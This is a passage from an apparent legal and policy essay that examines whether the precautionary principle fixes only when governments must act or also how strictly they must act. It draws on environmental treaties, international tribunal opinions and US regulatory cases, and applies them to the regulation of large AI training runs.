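The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which covers trade in genetically modified organisms, is better evidence for him. Its text is less severe than the unpopularity of these organisms might have led one to expect. It starts from a scientific risk assessment and provides only that a lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" a country from deciding whether to accept an import. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer fits the trend less well. Its preamble as amended in 1990, which the Parliament of Australia reproduces in *Selected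 Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), sets the aim of eliminating the substances that deplete ozone while "taking into account technical and economic considerations". Drafters had already combined a very strict goal with attention to cost before Rio.

The Bamako Convention shows that drafters could prescribe a severe response when they wanted one, so lawyers have reason not to read one into Principle 15, which omits it. But some earlier versions of precaution did include strictness, and later drafters removed it. Applegate regrets this change and blames it on persistent pressure from the United States and business. Although his evidence helps the trigger-only reading, he does not support it, because he wants minimizing harm to remain a core value of the principle.

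### A voluntary questionnaire against extinction

Suppose a duty worded like Principle 15 applies to AI, as Druzin and colleagues would argue. Scientific advisers warn a government that very large AI training runs could plausibly lead to human extinction, although nobody can estimate the probability. The government responds by sending developers a voluntary questionnaire about their safety work. The trigger-only reading seems to let the government do nothing more, and critics can object to this in several ways.

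Sandin and colleagues raise one objection themselves, because they think Principle 15 amounts to little more than a ban on arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that a product must be safe because nobody has proved it dangerous. Philosophers generally regard such arguments as trivially fallacious, so a rule against them looks like a truism. On this view, careful officials in the example's government would not need the duty to guide them.

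Fallacious arguments can still influence policy, as the long delay over asbestos suggests. Applegate says that even a minimal precautionary principle guards against what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "unprecaution", allowing new technologies without controls until somebody clearly demonstrates their harms. Demands for proof sometimes succeed in court too. Applegate notes that one American appeals court rejected industry's complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency had failed to quantify the elements of a decision precisely, but he cites *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) as a case in which another court was more receptive to such arguments. A legal rule against using uncertainty as an excuse could affect the outcome of these cases.

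The duty could also rule out the questionnaire, depending on why the government chose it. Officials used the forbidden excuse if they rejected compulsory safety tests because experts disagreed about the danger, but not if they rejected them because of the expense. The duty therefore has some content, but officials could easily evade it by recording a different reason. A court would have to check whether the evidence on cost supported their decision.

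If the officials' concern about cost is sincere, the questionnaire seems to satisfy the duty, and critics can say that a duty satisfied by a token measure is no duty at all. A defender of the trigger-only reading could answer that Principle 15 only removed an excuse, and that any obligation to act has to come from elsewhere, such as the right to life. This answer is consistent, but it means the precautionary principle alone doesn't oblige the government even to send the questionnaire.

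A better answer relies on the phrase "measures to prevent". A questionnaire that developers ignore prevents nothing, so it is hard to call a preventive measure. Research can be a legitimate response to uncertainty, and the European Commission accepts that even deciding to do nothing may be legitimate. But a government that chose research would need some prospect of learning something and acting on it. The questionnaire would be easier to defend if developers had to answer it and the government set a fixed date for deciding on further rules.

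The rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for delay still applies after the government has taken its first step. After issuing a questionnaire, for example, officials must still decide whether to require incident reports, outside testing or a license. If a stricter measure is cost-effective, they can't postpone it merely because the danger remains unproven. They may still conclude that a measure's likely benefit is too small to justify its cost.

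These answers give the duty a minimum that the voluntary questionnaire probably fails to meet. This concedes a little to the stringency reading, since a minimum affects strictness. The defender can reply that any duty to prevent something excludes measures that can't help prevent it, whether the threat is extinction or a polluted pond. The minimum does not rise with the size of the threat. Critics will find that unsatisfactory when the threat is extinction, but they need an argument from outside the wording of Principle 15 to raise the minimum.

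The term "cost-effective" in Principle 15 constrains how a government pursues a goal but doesn't help it choose the goal. This answers the last objection, that the term already constrains the response and so Principle 15 must also bear on strictness. If a government wants to know who is training very large models, a compulsory questionnaire may cost little more than a voluntary one and produce far more answers, which would make the voluntary one a poor choice. If it wants to halve the risk of extinction, it needs a much stricter rule. The voluntary questionnaire is cheap but probably achieves nothing towards that goal, so it isn't cost-effective there either.

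Under Applegate's broader interpretation, "cost-effective" could also help determine the goal, but the strictness would then come from the economic comparison, not from the duty to act before proof. Stone is puzzled that supporters of precaution accepted the term, since he would have expected most of them to oppose it. Their acceptance is less puzzling if precaution sets only the trigger, because governments could then give up uncertainty as an excuse for delay while keeping cost as a legitimate reason for it.

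## The case that precaution also sets strictness

People often call one policy more precautionary than another, which makes sense only if precaution comes in degrees. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, treats precaution as a continuous variable and defines a policy as more precautionary the earlier and more stringently it acts against an uncertain future risk. Strictness is then part of what precaution means, so if two governments act equally early, the stricter one is more precautionary.

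Wiener uses this measure to compare Europe with the United States and finds that neither was consistently more precautionary. By 2003 Europe had sought stricter rules on hormones in beef, genetically modified food and climate change, and many commentators had concluded that it was now the more cautious. But the United States was more precautionary about other dangers, including fine-particle air pollution and mad cow disease in blood.

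The measure includes no rule for weighing timing against strictness. Suppose one country requires notice of large AI training runs in 2025, while another does nothing until 2030 and then bans them. The first acts earlier and the second acts more strictly, so the measure can't settle which is more precautionary overall. A government also can't use a scale of caution to decide how cautious to be. Wiener shares Stone's complaint about texts worded like Rio Principle 15, which he calls unobjectionable but not very helpful.

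Supporters of the stringency reading therefore need a rule that sets the level of protection when risks are uncertain. Stewart describes three: a margin of safety, a requirement to use the best available technology, and a ban until somebody proves safety. He counts the first as a weak version of the precautionary principle and the other two as strong versions, which he rejects. Other scholars defend a more flexible rule that reverses the burden of proof.

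### Adding a margin of safety

Under the margin-of-safety version, regulators must keep an activity below the level at which studies have found or predicted no harm. Toxicologists routinely do something like this for chemicals in food, by finding the highest daily dose that causes no visible harm to laboratory animals and usually dividing it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. When the studies are poor, toxicologists may divide by a larger number, so greater uncertainty leads to a stricter limit.

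The regulator has to establish a starting level that appears safe and give reasons for doubting that it is safe for everyone, but it does not have to show that doses between 0.5 and 50 milligrams hurt anybody. The company has to keep exposure below the limit but does not have to prove anything. The US Clean Air Act uses a margin of this kind, requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) cites these standards as an example of precaution that does not shift the burden of proof.

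A margin of safety needs a starting level, but for some chemicals that cause cancer, scientists know of no safe dose. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, presumes that companies cannot adequately control the risks of chemicals without a known safe threshold. A regulator worried about catastrophic harm from AI would have a similar problem, because no experiments have shown at what level of capability the harm begins.

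The size of the margin is also a choice. Dividing by 100 is a convention, and a regulator who divided by 10 or 1,000 would also be adding a margin of safety. Under this version, regulators should be stricter than the known evidence requires, and stricter still when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't specify by how much.

### Requiring the best available technology

Stewart's best-available-technology version of the precautionary principle applies to activities with an uncertain potential for significant harm. Companies must use the best technology available to reduce the risk, unless they show that their activity presents no appreciable risk. The regulator has to establish that significant harm is possible and find out what the best controls can achieve. It doesn't have to estimate the size of the risk, which is a considerable advantage when no estimate is possible.

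American law treats many toxic air pollutants in roughly this way. Sachs notes that companies emitting them must install the "maximum achievable control technology" but do not have to eliminate their emissions. The state of engineering then determines how strict the rule is. If somebody invents a better filter, the rule can become stricter even though scientists have learned nothing new about the pollutant.

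This approach is weak because it disconnects strictness from danger. A factory that emits a mild irritant might have to install the same filter as one that emits a possible carcinogen. If the best filter catches only 30 percent of a deadly pollutant, the factory may release the other 70 percent. Applied to AI, the rule would protect people only as well as existing safeguards do. If no developer knew how to make a very powerful model safe, a company could still train it as long as it used the best safeguards available.

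Regulators also have to decide what counts as available. A technology that one rich company can afford may bankrupt its competitors, so regulators often end up considering cost after all. And companies have less reason to develop better controls if they expect the regulator to make them install whatever they invent.

### Banning an activity until somebody proves it safe

The prohibitory version uses the same threshold of uncertain but significant harm, and bans the activity unless its proponent shows that it presents no appreciable risk. The regulator only has to show that harm is possible, while the proponent has to do the research and persuade the regulator. This version specifies how strict regulation should be more completely than any other, because the initial response to every threat that meets the threshold is a ban.

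How strict the duty is then depends on what the proponent must prove. Wiener warns that requiring proponents to show that an activity would cause no harm would amount to a permanent ban. Medicine and manufacturing could not meet that requirement, and neither could precautionary regulation itself, since a rule that reduces one danger may create another. Stewart's wording is milder because it allows risks that are not appreciable. But that test is still very difficult to meet for a threat like human extinction. If experts cannot estimate the probability at all, a developer will struggle to show that it is small enough to ignore.

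Stewart's objection that uncertainty alone doesn't justify precaution is especially strong here. Suppose scientists know that one chemical will kill five in every million people who use it. A second chemical is less well understood and may kill anywhere from zero to ten in a million, with five as the best estimate. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the prohibitory version bans only the second chemical. A regulator could still allow the first if its benefits were large enough. A supporter could reply that a ban gives scientists time to find the true figure. This is a good reason for a temporary ban if the research is likely to succeed, but it doesn't support banning every uncertain danger until somebody proves it harmless.

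### Reversing the burden of proof

Sachs defends a strong precautionary principle that is more flexible than Stewart's prohibitory version. Under this principle, governments should presumptively regulate any activity or product that poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat. Whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of overcoming that presumption. The initial restriction can be a ban, a limit on use or a compulsory warning.

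Sachs's main example is the approval of medicines in the United States. After a drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than a hundred people in the 1930s, public outcry led Congress to pass a 1938 law requiring the government to review new drugs before sale. At first, a drug was approved automatically unless the government objected. Since 1962, a company has had to wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can withhold it without proving that the drug is dangerous. The company must produce the evidence, mainly from clinical trials, and persuade the agency that the drug is safe and effective.

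By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals in the United States, long required the EPA to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Sachs reports that the agency managed this for only five chemicals in 35 years. About 84,000 chemicals had entered commerce, and basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of them. Companies had little reason to test their products, because a bad result could help the regulator or people suing for damages. Only 15 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals contained any health or safety information. Congress rewrote the act in 2016, after Sachs's article appeared.

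REACH gives companies a reason to do the research. They may not make or import ten tons or more of a chemical in the European Union without submitting basic toxicity data. After a set date, they also need authorization to sell a chemical of "very high concern", such as one that causes cancer. To get it, a company must show that it can adequately control the risks or, failing that, that the benefits exceed the risks and no suitable substitute exists. The European Commission expected about 1,500 of some 30,000 registered chemicals to be of very high concern.

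Reversing the burden of proof has more effect when the standard of proof is high. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that a chemical is safe. If the law required showing only that a claim was more likely than not, the manufacturer could prove safety and the government could not prove danger, so the chemical would stay on sale whoever had the burden. But if the law required 95 percent confidence, neither side could prove its case, so the chemical would stay on sale if the government had the burden and come off the market if the manufacturer did.

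The law must also define what the company has to prove, which Sachs leaves to legislators. They might require a company to show that its product will cause no substantial harm, that it uses the best safety technology, or that the benefits outweigh the costs. His principle does not specify how serious a threat must be, which restriction applies at the start, or how much information the company must supply. He compares it to due process, a broad constitutional principle that courts have had to work out case by case.

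Sachs is one of the most committed defenders of the stringency reading, yet he lets legislation determine most of the strictness, which is awkward for that reading. But his principle does set a minimum. Some restriction has to apply until the company makes its case, and he sees little point in shifting the burden if the company has almost nothing to prove. A legislature that followed him could not leave a dangerous-looking AI training run unregulated merely because nobody had shown that it would cause harm. It could still choose between a ban and much milder restrictions while it waited for the developer's evidence.

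Sachs also answers Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option. All fifty states forbid practicing medicine without a license. Licensing protects patients from untrained surgeons but reduces the supply of doctors, and Sachs cites a government estimate that 65 million Americans live in areas with too few health professionals. Lives are at risk either way, yet legislators had no difficulty requiring doctors to prove their competence first. Lawmakers can also write exceptions into a strict rule. For example, an international treaty on long-lasting pollutants bans the insecticide DDT but lets countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

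These examples show that strict rules can work even when they create risks of their own. They are weaker evidence that precaution was the reason for choosing those rules. Legislators require medical licenses because they think untrained surgeons would do more harm than a shortage of doctors, which is the kind of comparison Sunstein recommends.

Sachs accepts that reversing the burden of proof doesn't suit every danger. An earthquake or an epidemic, for example, has no proponent who could be asked to prove that it is safe. The reviewing agency may also need many highly trained staff, and if it lacks them, its approval may mean little. Sachs cites the lax federal oversight before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He would reserve the approach for serious threats that lawsuits and other milder methods handle badly, for instance because the company responsible could never pay for the damage.

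A very large AI training run meets some of these conditions. It has an identifiable developer, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that developer owns. But a regulator would need experts who could judge the developer's evidence, and an agreed test of catastrophic risk comparable to clinical trials for medicines.

### Due diligence on the seabed

Legislatures are free to adopt or reject any of these rules, so the stringency reading would have firmer support if international law already required states to be stricter about graver threats. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from the duty of due diligence, which requires states to make appropriate efforts to prevent harm.

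Companies can explore or mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors them. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed disputes chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on what a sponsoring state must do. The state must make its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules, but it does not have to guarantee compliance (paragraph 110). The measures it takes must be "reasonably appropriate" (paragraph 120).

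How much effort this requires depends on the activity. In paragraph 117, the chamber said that due diligence "has to be more severe for the riskier activities". Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, which is less risky than mining it, so a state must supervise a mine more carefully than a survey. The standard can also change with scientific and technological knowledge. A pollution-monitoring method that once satisfied the duty might fall short once a much better one existed.

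The chamber dealt with precaution separately. The international regulations on seabed exploration require sponsoring states to apply Rio Principle 15, and the chamber held that this makes a non-binding declaration binding on them (paragraph 127). It also noted the limits in the principle's wording (paragraphs 128 and 129). According to ITLOS's summary of the opinion, precaution is also an integral part of due diligence and applies beyond those regulations. The American Society of International Law explains that states must therefore act on "plausible indications of potential risk" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient (paragraph 131 of the opinion).

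Read separately, these paragraphs support the trigger-only reading: precaution brings unproven dangers within the duty, and the riskiness of the activity determines how strict the state must be. But a supporter of the stringency reading can combine them. Suppose there is weak but plausible evidence that mining a deposit would wipe out species that live nowhere else. Under paragraph 131, the sponsoring state can't ignore this danger. Paragraph 117 then requires more care than for a mine that might only cloud the water for a week, so the state would have to be strict about a grave but unproven threat.

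The word "riskier" is a problem for this argument. Risk usually combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, and paragraph 117 does not explain how to rank activities when nobody knows the likelihood. The argument works if severity alone can raise the standard, but if a state also needs some idea of the probability, deep uncertainty could leave the required level of care unsettled.

### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

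In May 2024 the full tribunal gave an advisory opinion on climate change that a group of small island states had asked for. Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, explains that the tribunal classified greenhouse gas emissions from human activity as marine pollution. States that have joined the law of the sea convention must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. This is a duty of due diligence, and the tribunal called its standard "stringent" (paragraph 441(3)(c) and (d) and 441(4)(c)).

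The tribunal called the due diligence standard "stringent" because climate change creates a high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea. Several participants, including Mauritius and Belize, had argued for a stringent standard on similar grounds. The tribunal also linked due diligence to the precautionary approach, but it did not need scientific uncertainty to justify the strictness, because it relied on the gravity of the danger.

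Cheigh points out that the tribunal never said what "stringent" due diligence involves. A state sued over its emissions would want to know what it should have done. He looks for an answer in the precautionary approach and in the International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing harm across borders. If lawyers accept his suggestion, precaution may influence strictness after all, by helping to define a standard the tribunal adopted for another reason.

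The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, also required a stringent standard of due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In paragraph 246, on the national climate plans that countries prepare under the Paris Agreement, the court based this standard on the seriousness of the threat. Each country must do its utmost to make its plan as ambitious as possible. The court treated precaution as one of several considerations that help determine what due diligence requires, along with scientific information, international standards and each country's capabilities.

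The court could be more specific about the result than the tribunal. It held that national plans, taken together, must be capable of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. But that figure came from the Paris Agreement and later decisions by its parties, and could not have been derived from precaution or due diligence. States have agreed on no comparable target for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a court that required stringent due diligence for AI would have much less to measure a government's efforts against.

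Climate change is also a poor test of how precaution affects strictness, because both courts could rely on a large body of well-established evidence that emissions cause severe harm. Justice Preston, whose test separates precaution from the prevention of known dangers, might call much of this prevention. The opinions are good authority for being strict about a grave and well-documented threat, but weaker authority for being strict about an equally grave threat whose existence experts still dispute, such as human extinction from AI.

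### Pulp Mills and the limits of due diligence

International law gives little support to the reversal of the burden of proof that Sachs defends. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had allowed a pulp mill to pollute the river on their border. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant environmental damage. The court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the two countries' treaty on the river, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof (paragraph 164). The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but that the evidence did not show that Uruguay had breached its duties to protect the river from pollution.

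The judgment concerns what one state must prove against another under a particular treaty, so it doesn't prevent a legislature from making companies prove that their products are safe, as American drug law does. But it makes it hard to argue that precaution automatically shifts the burden of proof. In its 2011 opinion, the seabed chamber cited the same judgment as a sign of what ASIL describes as a "trend" toward making precaution part of customary international law. The precautionary approach can therefore gain legal force without reversing the burden of proof.

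The rulings also all concern the environment. Even there, a trend toward customary law is not an established rule, though Trouwborst had argued for a customary duty before the chamber gave its opinion. Druzin and colleagues go beyond the environment, arguing that precaution now covers any existential risk to humanity and so obliges states to regulate AI. They can cite the seabed and climate opinions as analogies, but none of these opinions extends the principle that far.

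Finally, a strict standard of conduct does not determine which measure a government must adopt. The seabed chamber admitted in paragraph 117 that the content of due diligence is hard to describe precisely. Suppose three governments had to exercise stringent due diligence over large AI training runs. One might require a license for each run, another might station inspectors at developers' data centers, and a third might make developers stop whenever an outside tester found a dangerous capability. A court could find that each government had made the necessary effort, even though the rules would affect developers very differently.

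Some government responses would still fall short of due diligence. The seabed chamber quoted paragraph 197 of *Pulp Mills*, under which due diligence requires a state to adopt rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them and monitoring private companies. A government that required developers to report dangerous test results but never read the reports would breach the duty, however strict its law was.

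## Where American law lets cost enter

Wiener observes that the United States has often regulated in a precautionary way but has never adopted precaution as a general principle. Congress instead deals with dangers one statute at a time. Many of these statutes have one clause on when an agency may or must regulate and another on how strict its rule must be, so Congress can make cost relevant to either, both or neither. Most of the leading cases concern the stage at which an agency may or must consider cost.

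### Lead in gasoline

Refiners used to add lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, and cars released it in their exhaust. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control or prohibit a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. Makers of the additives objected that nobody had shown that lead from cars had made anyone ill. This was hard to prove because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint.

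In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national environmental rules, upheld the cuts by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that people are endangered when harm threatens them, even if no injury follows. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm could be enough. He wrote that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" under a precautionary statute. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977 by changing the wording of several parts of the act to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

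EPA did not have to weigh costs against benefits before it acted on health grounds. It only had to consider whether there were other feasible ways to meet the emission standards for cars. The same section of the act did require a cost-benefit analysis when EPA restricted a fuel for damaging pollution-control devices, so Congress had evidently considered when to require one. The words "control or prohibit" let EPA choose how strict to be, from a mild limit to a ban.

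The same court took a similar view of a different statute in August 2026. EPA had listed PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous under the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of contaminated sites and covers substances that "may present substantial danger". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA’s PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule*, the judges held that EPA must show a substantial risk that is scientifically possible, but need not prove that harm will occur. They also rejected industry's challenges to EPA's cost estimates. National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay* reports that industry groups did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

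The judges stressed that listing a chemical does not make any company liable until regulators take further steps. A court can more easily accept a low threshold when meeting it has so few automatic consequences.

### Benzene and cotton dust

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, must meet a stricter test before it can regulate. In 1978 it lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, but the evidence came mainly from workers exposed to far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so its policy was to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and around $200 million more in the first year.

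The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens's plurality opinion, which became the leading one, held that OSHA must show that workers face a "significant risk" at existing exposures before it can set any standard. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The agency could still use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions.

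Stevens left open whether the benefits of a standard must also bear some relation to its costs. The Court answered that question a year later in the Cotton Dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that can leave textile workers permanently short of breath. OSHA had set new limits that it expected to cost the industry about $656 million. Manufacturers argued that OSHA should first have compared this cost with the benefits.

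The majority rejected that argument because Congress had already made the comparison. The statute requires OSHA to set the standard for toxic materials that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan read "feasible" to mean capable of being done. Cost therefore mattered only if the industry as a whole could not bear it. Suppose a $100 million filter would prevent ten cases of brown lung. The filter might fail a cost-benefit test, but a feasibility standard would require it if the industry could afford it and the workers faced a significant risk.

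Requiring only feasible protections can also leave workers in danger. OSHA estimated that about 13 percent of workers would still develop at least mild symptoms of byssinosis at the strictest of its new limits. The law allowed this because no cheaper or better technology was ready.

The Court's demanding trigger delayed the benzene rule for years but did not make it milder. OSHA collected more evidence, quantified the risk, and in 1987 again adopted a limit of 1 part per million. The decision also affected other agencies. Wiener credits it, together with a 1983 guidebook from the National Academy of Sciences, with making scientific risk assessment the usual basis for American risk regulation.

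### Air quality standards

The Clean Air Act's national air quality standards, which include a margin of safety, cover common pollutants such as ozone and soot. The trigger, similar to the one in *Ethyl*, is emissions that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. Once EPA lists a pollutant, it must set a standard "requisite to protect the public health". In 1997 the agency tightened the standards for ozone and fine particles, and truckers and other businesses sued.

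In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA may not consider the cost of meeting national air quality standards when it sets them. The industry challengers had argued, as Sunstein later did about arsenic, that expensive standards could themselves damage health. Justice Antonin Scalia thought Congress would have expressly mentioned a factor with so much power to cancel out the direct effects on health.

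The decision bars EPA from considering cost when it sets the standard, but doesn't give it a formula for choosing the level. Scalia defined "requisite" as sufficient but no more than necessary. For a pollutant with no known safe level, EPA can't derive a number from that definition, since only zero would remove all risk. Justice Stephen Breyer added in a separate opinion that Congress had not demanded zero, and that EPA could consider which risks people ordinarily accept. States can consider cost later, when they decide which factories, power plants and vehicles must cut their emissions to meet the national standard.

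This arrangement is still in place. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to revoke the Biden administration's stricter soot standard, rejecting claims by industry groups and Republican-led states that EPA had no power to issue it (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

### Mercury from power plants

Congress used different words for mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power plants. EPA had to study the danger that would remain after other pollution controls took effect, and then regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that cost was irrelevant to this finding because it would consider cost later, when it set the emission limits.

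In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate at all. According to EPA figures cited in the opinion, the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, at least 1,600 times the $4 million to $6 million in annual benefits that EPA could quantify from reducing hazardous pollutants. But the equipment used to comply would also remove other pollutants, mainly fine particles, and including those effects raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

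The rule's benefits therefore far exceeded its costs or fell far short of them, depending on which benefits EPA could count. The Court did not decide which ones it could count, because EPA had not relied on the figures when it made its finding. The Court also did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis. Scalia, writing for the majority, held only that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good.

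All nine justices agreed that EPA had to consider cost at some point, but Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, disagreed with the majority about when. She compared the agency to a car owner who decides to replace worn brake pads before comparing prices, knowing there will be time to find an affordable set. By law, the minimum limits for existing plants had to match what the best-performing 12 percent already achieved, and EPA would consider cost before setting stricter ones.

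The dispute over when to consider cost made little difference to emissions. Many plants had already installed the equipment, and in 2016 EPA considered cost and again found regulation appropriate. The timing matters more if an agency can change course before companies have spent the money.

The table sets out where cost counted in each of the Supreme Court cases and in *Ethyl*.

| Case | Trigger test | Strictness test | Stage at which cost counts |
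|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* (1976) | Emissions "will endanger" health; a threat of harm is enough | EPA may "control or prohibit" the additive | Choice of control, when EPA considers other feasible measures |
| Benzene (1980) | Significant risk, which OSHA must show | Lowest feasible exposure | Not part of the significant-risk test; the Court left its role in strictness open |
| Cotton Dust (1981) | Significant risk | Most protective feasible standard | Strictness, but only as a limit on what the industry can bear |
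| *Whitman* (2001) | Emissions may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare | Level "requisite" to protect health, with a margin of safety | Neither stage; states may consider it when they carry out the standard |
| *Michigan* (2015) | Regulation is "appropriate and necessary" | What the best-performing plants achieve, or stricter | Trigger, and any limit stricter than the minimum |

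### Greenhouse gases from 2007 to 2026

The longest fight over a trigger concerns greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. Under section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act, EPA "shall" set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. Environmental groups asked the agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under this section. EPA refused in 2003, citing doubts about the science, the government's voluntary programs and its negotiations with other countries.

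The Supreme Court rejected these reasons in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act and that EPA must base a refusal to regulate on the test Congress had set, whether the emissions contribute to a danger. EPA could cite uncertainty about climate change as a reason not to decide only if the uncertainty was too profound for it to form a reasoned judgment. This is close to the rule in Rio Principle 15, with an exception for cases where the evidence supports no judgment.

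The Court was much less demanding about strictness. If EPA found a danger, it would have to regulate, but it would keep considerable freedom over the timing and content of its rules. EPA can consider cost at this stage, because section 202(a) lets it give manufacturers time to develop the necessary technology, with "appropriate consideration to the cost of compliance".

In December 2009 EPA issued the endangerment finding, concluding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new American vehicles contribute to the problem. It estimated that American vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. The agency acknowledged that it would usually expect a larger share before regulating a source of local pollution, but reasoned that nobody would solve a global problem if every small contributor could decline to act. The first standards for cars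 followed in 2010 and for heavier trucks in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*.

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Relying on *Ethyl*, the judges reasoned that an agency that waits for certainty can often only react to harm. They held that EPA did not have to specify a numerical level of risk at which danger begins, and that the cost and difficulty of the resulting regulations should not affect the finding.

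In February 2026, EPA repealed the finding and all the vehicle standards based on it. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives several legal grounds, each of which EPA considers sufficient. The agency now reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argues that Congress would have had to clearly authorize such far-reaching regulation. EPA expresses doubts about the old finding on climate science but does not rely on a new one.

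Another of EPA's grounds is that it can't create a duty to regulate without analyzing and issuing the standards at the same time. In 2009 it had interpreted the statute's silence as permission to publish the finding first and work out the standards later. The new reading would not formally make cost part of the trigger, and EPA says cost is not a reason for it. In practice, though, officials who had to prepare the finding and the standards together would know how expensive a finding of danger would be before they made it.

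EPA openly considers cost in only one of the grounds, which it calls futility. The agency estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would prevent 0.037°C of warming by 2100. Standards that cut those emissions by half would prevent about 0.019°C. For comparison, EPA notes that measured global temperatures varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. It considers trillions of dollars in costs unreasonable for such a small effect.

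The figures show that vehicle standards can't stop climate change by themselves. They are weaker evidence that the standards do no good, because year-to-year variation does not measure harm. A small permanent rise in temperature affects the whole world even if nobody can detect it in a single year's readings. The same argument could also be used to excuse almost any other source of similar size, which was the outcome EPA wanted to avoid in 2009. A cost-benefit analysis would have to value the avoided warming and compare it with the cost, and EPA states that it did not rely on the one it prepared.

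The repeal also has to overcome the Supreme Court's 2007 decision that section 202 lets EPA regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. The Volokh Conspiracy post *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) expresses some sympathy for EPA's contrary reading of the act, which its writer once defended in a brief. But it notes that the Court rarely revisits its interpretation of a statute, and argues that if the decision was wrong, Congress would have to correct it.

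Young people and a coalition of environmental and health groups sued within days of the announcement (Common Dreams, *US Youth, Climate Coalition Sue to Stop Trump EPA*), and many states and cities followed. On July 29 most of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case. They objected that EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public had its chance to comment, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw 2026) reports that on October 5 a panel of judges declined to suspend the repeal during the lawsuit. The repeal remained in force, but the court had not yet ruled on whether it was lawful.

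### Weak rules and avoided triggers

These cases suggest two problems for anyone drafting a precautionary duty. If the law requires an agency to act but doesn't set how strict its rule must be, the agency can comply by issuing a weak one. A very strict standard, however, gives the agency a reason to avoid finding that the trigger has been met.

The vehicle standards are good evidence of the weak-rule problem. Under rules that the Obama administration adopted in 2012, new cars had to improve by about 5 percent a year. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut this to 1.5 percent a year, and in 2024 the Biden administration adopted much stricter limits. All three relied on the same endangerment finding. The finding guaranteed a rule of some kind, but how strict the rule was depended largely on which administration was in office. A bare duty to regulate large AI training runs could produce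 similar swings in strictness.

In the 1970s, EPA tried to avoid setting a national air quality standard for lead, which it would have had to do if it listed lead as a pollutant. The agency accepted that lead in the air endangered health and came from many sources, but it preferred to rely on its limits for lead in gasoline, where it had much more choice over how strict to be. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (1976), a federal appeals court in New York ordered it to list lead.

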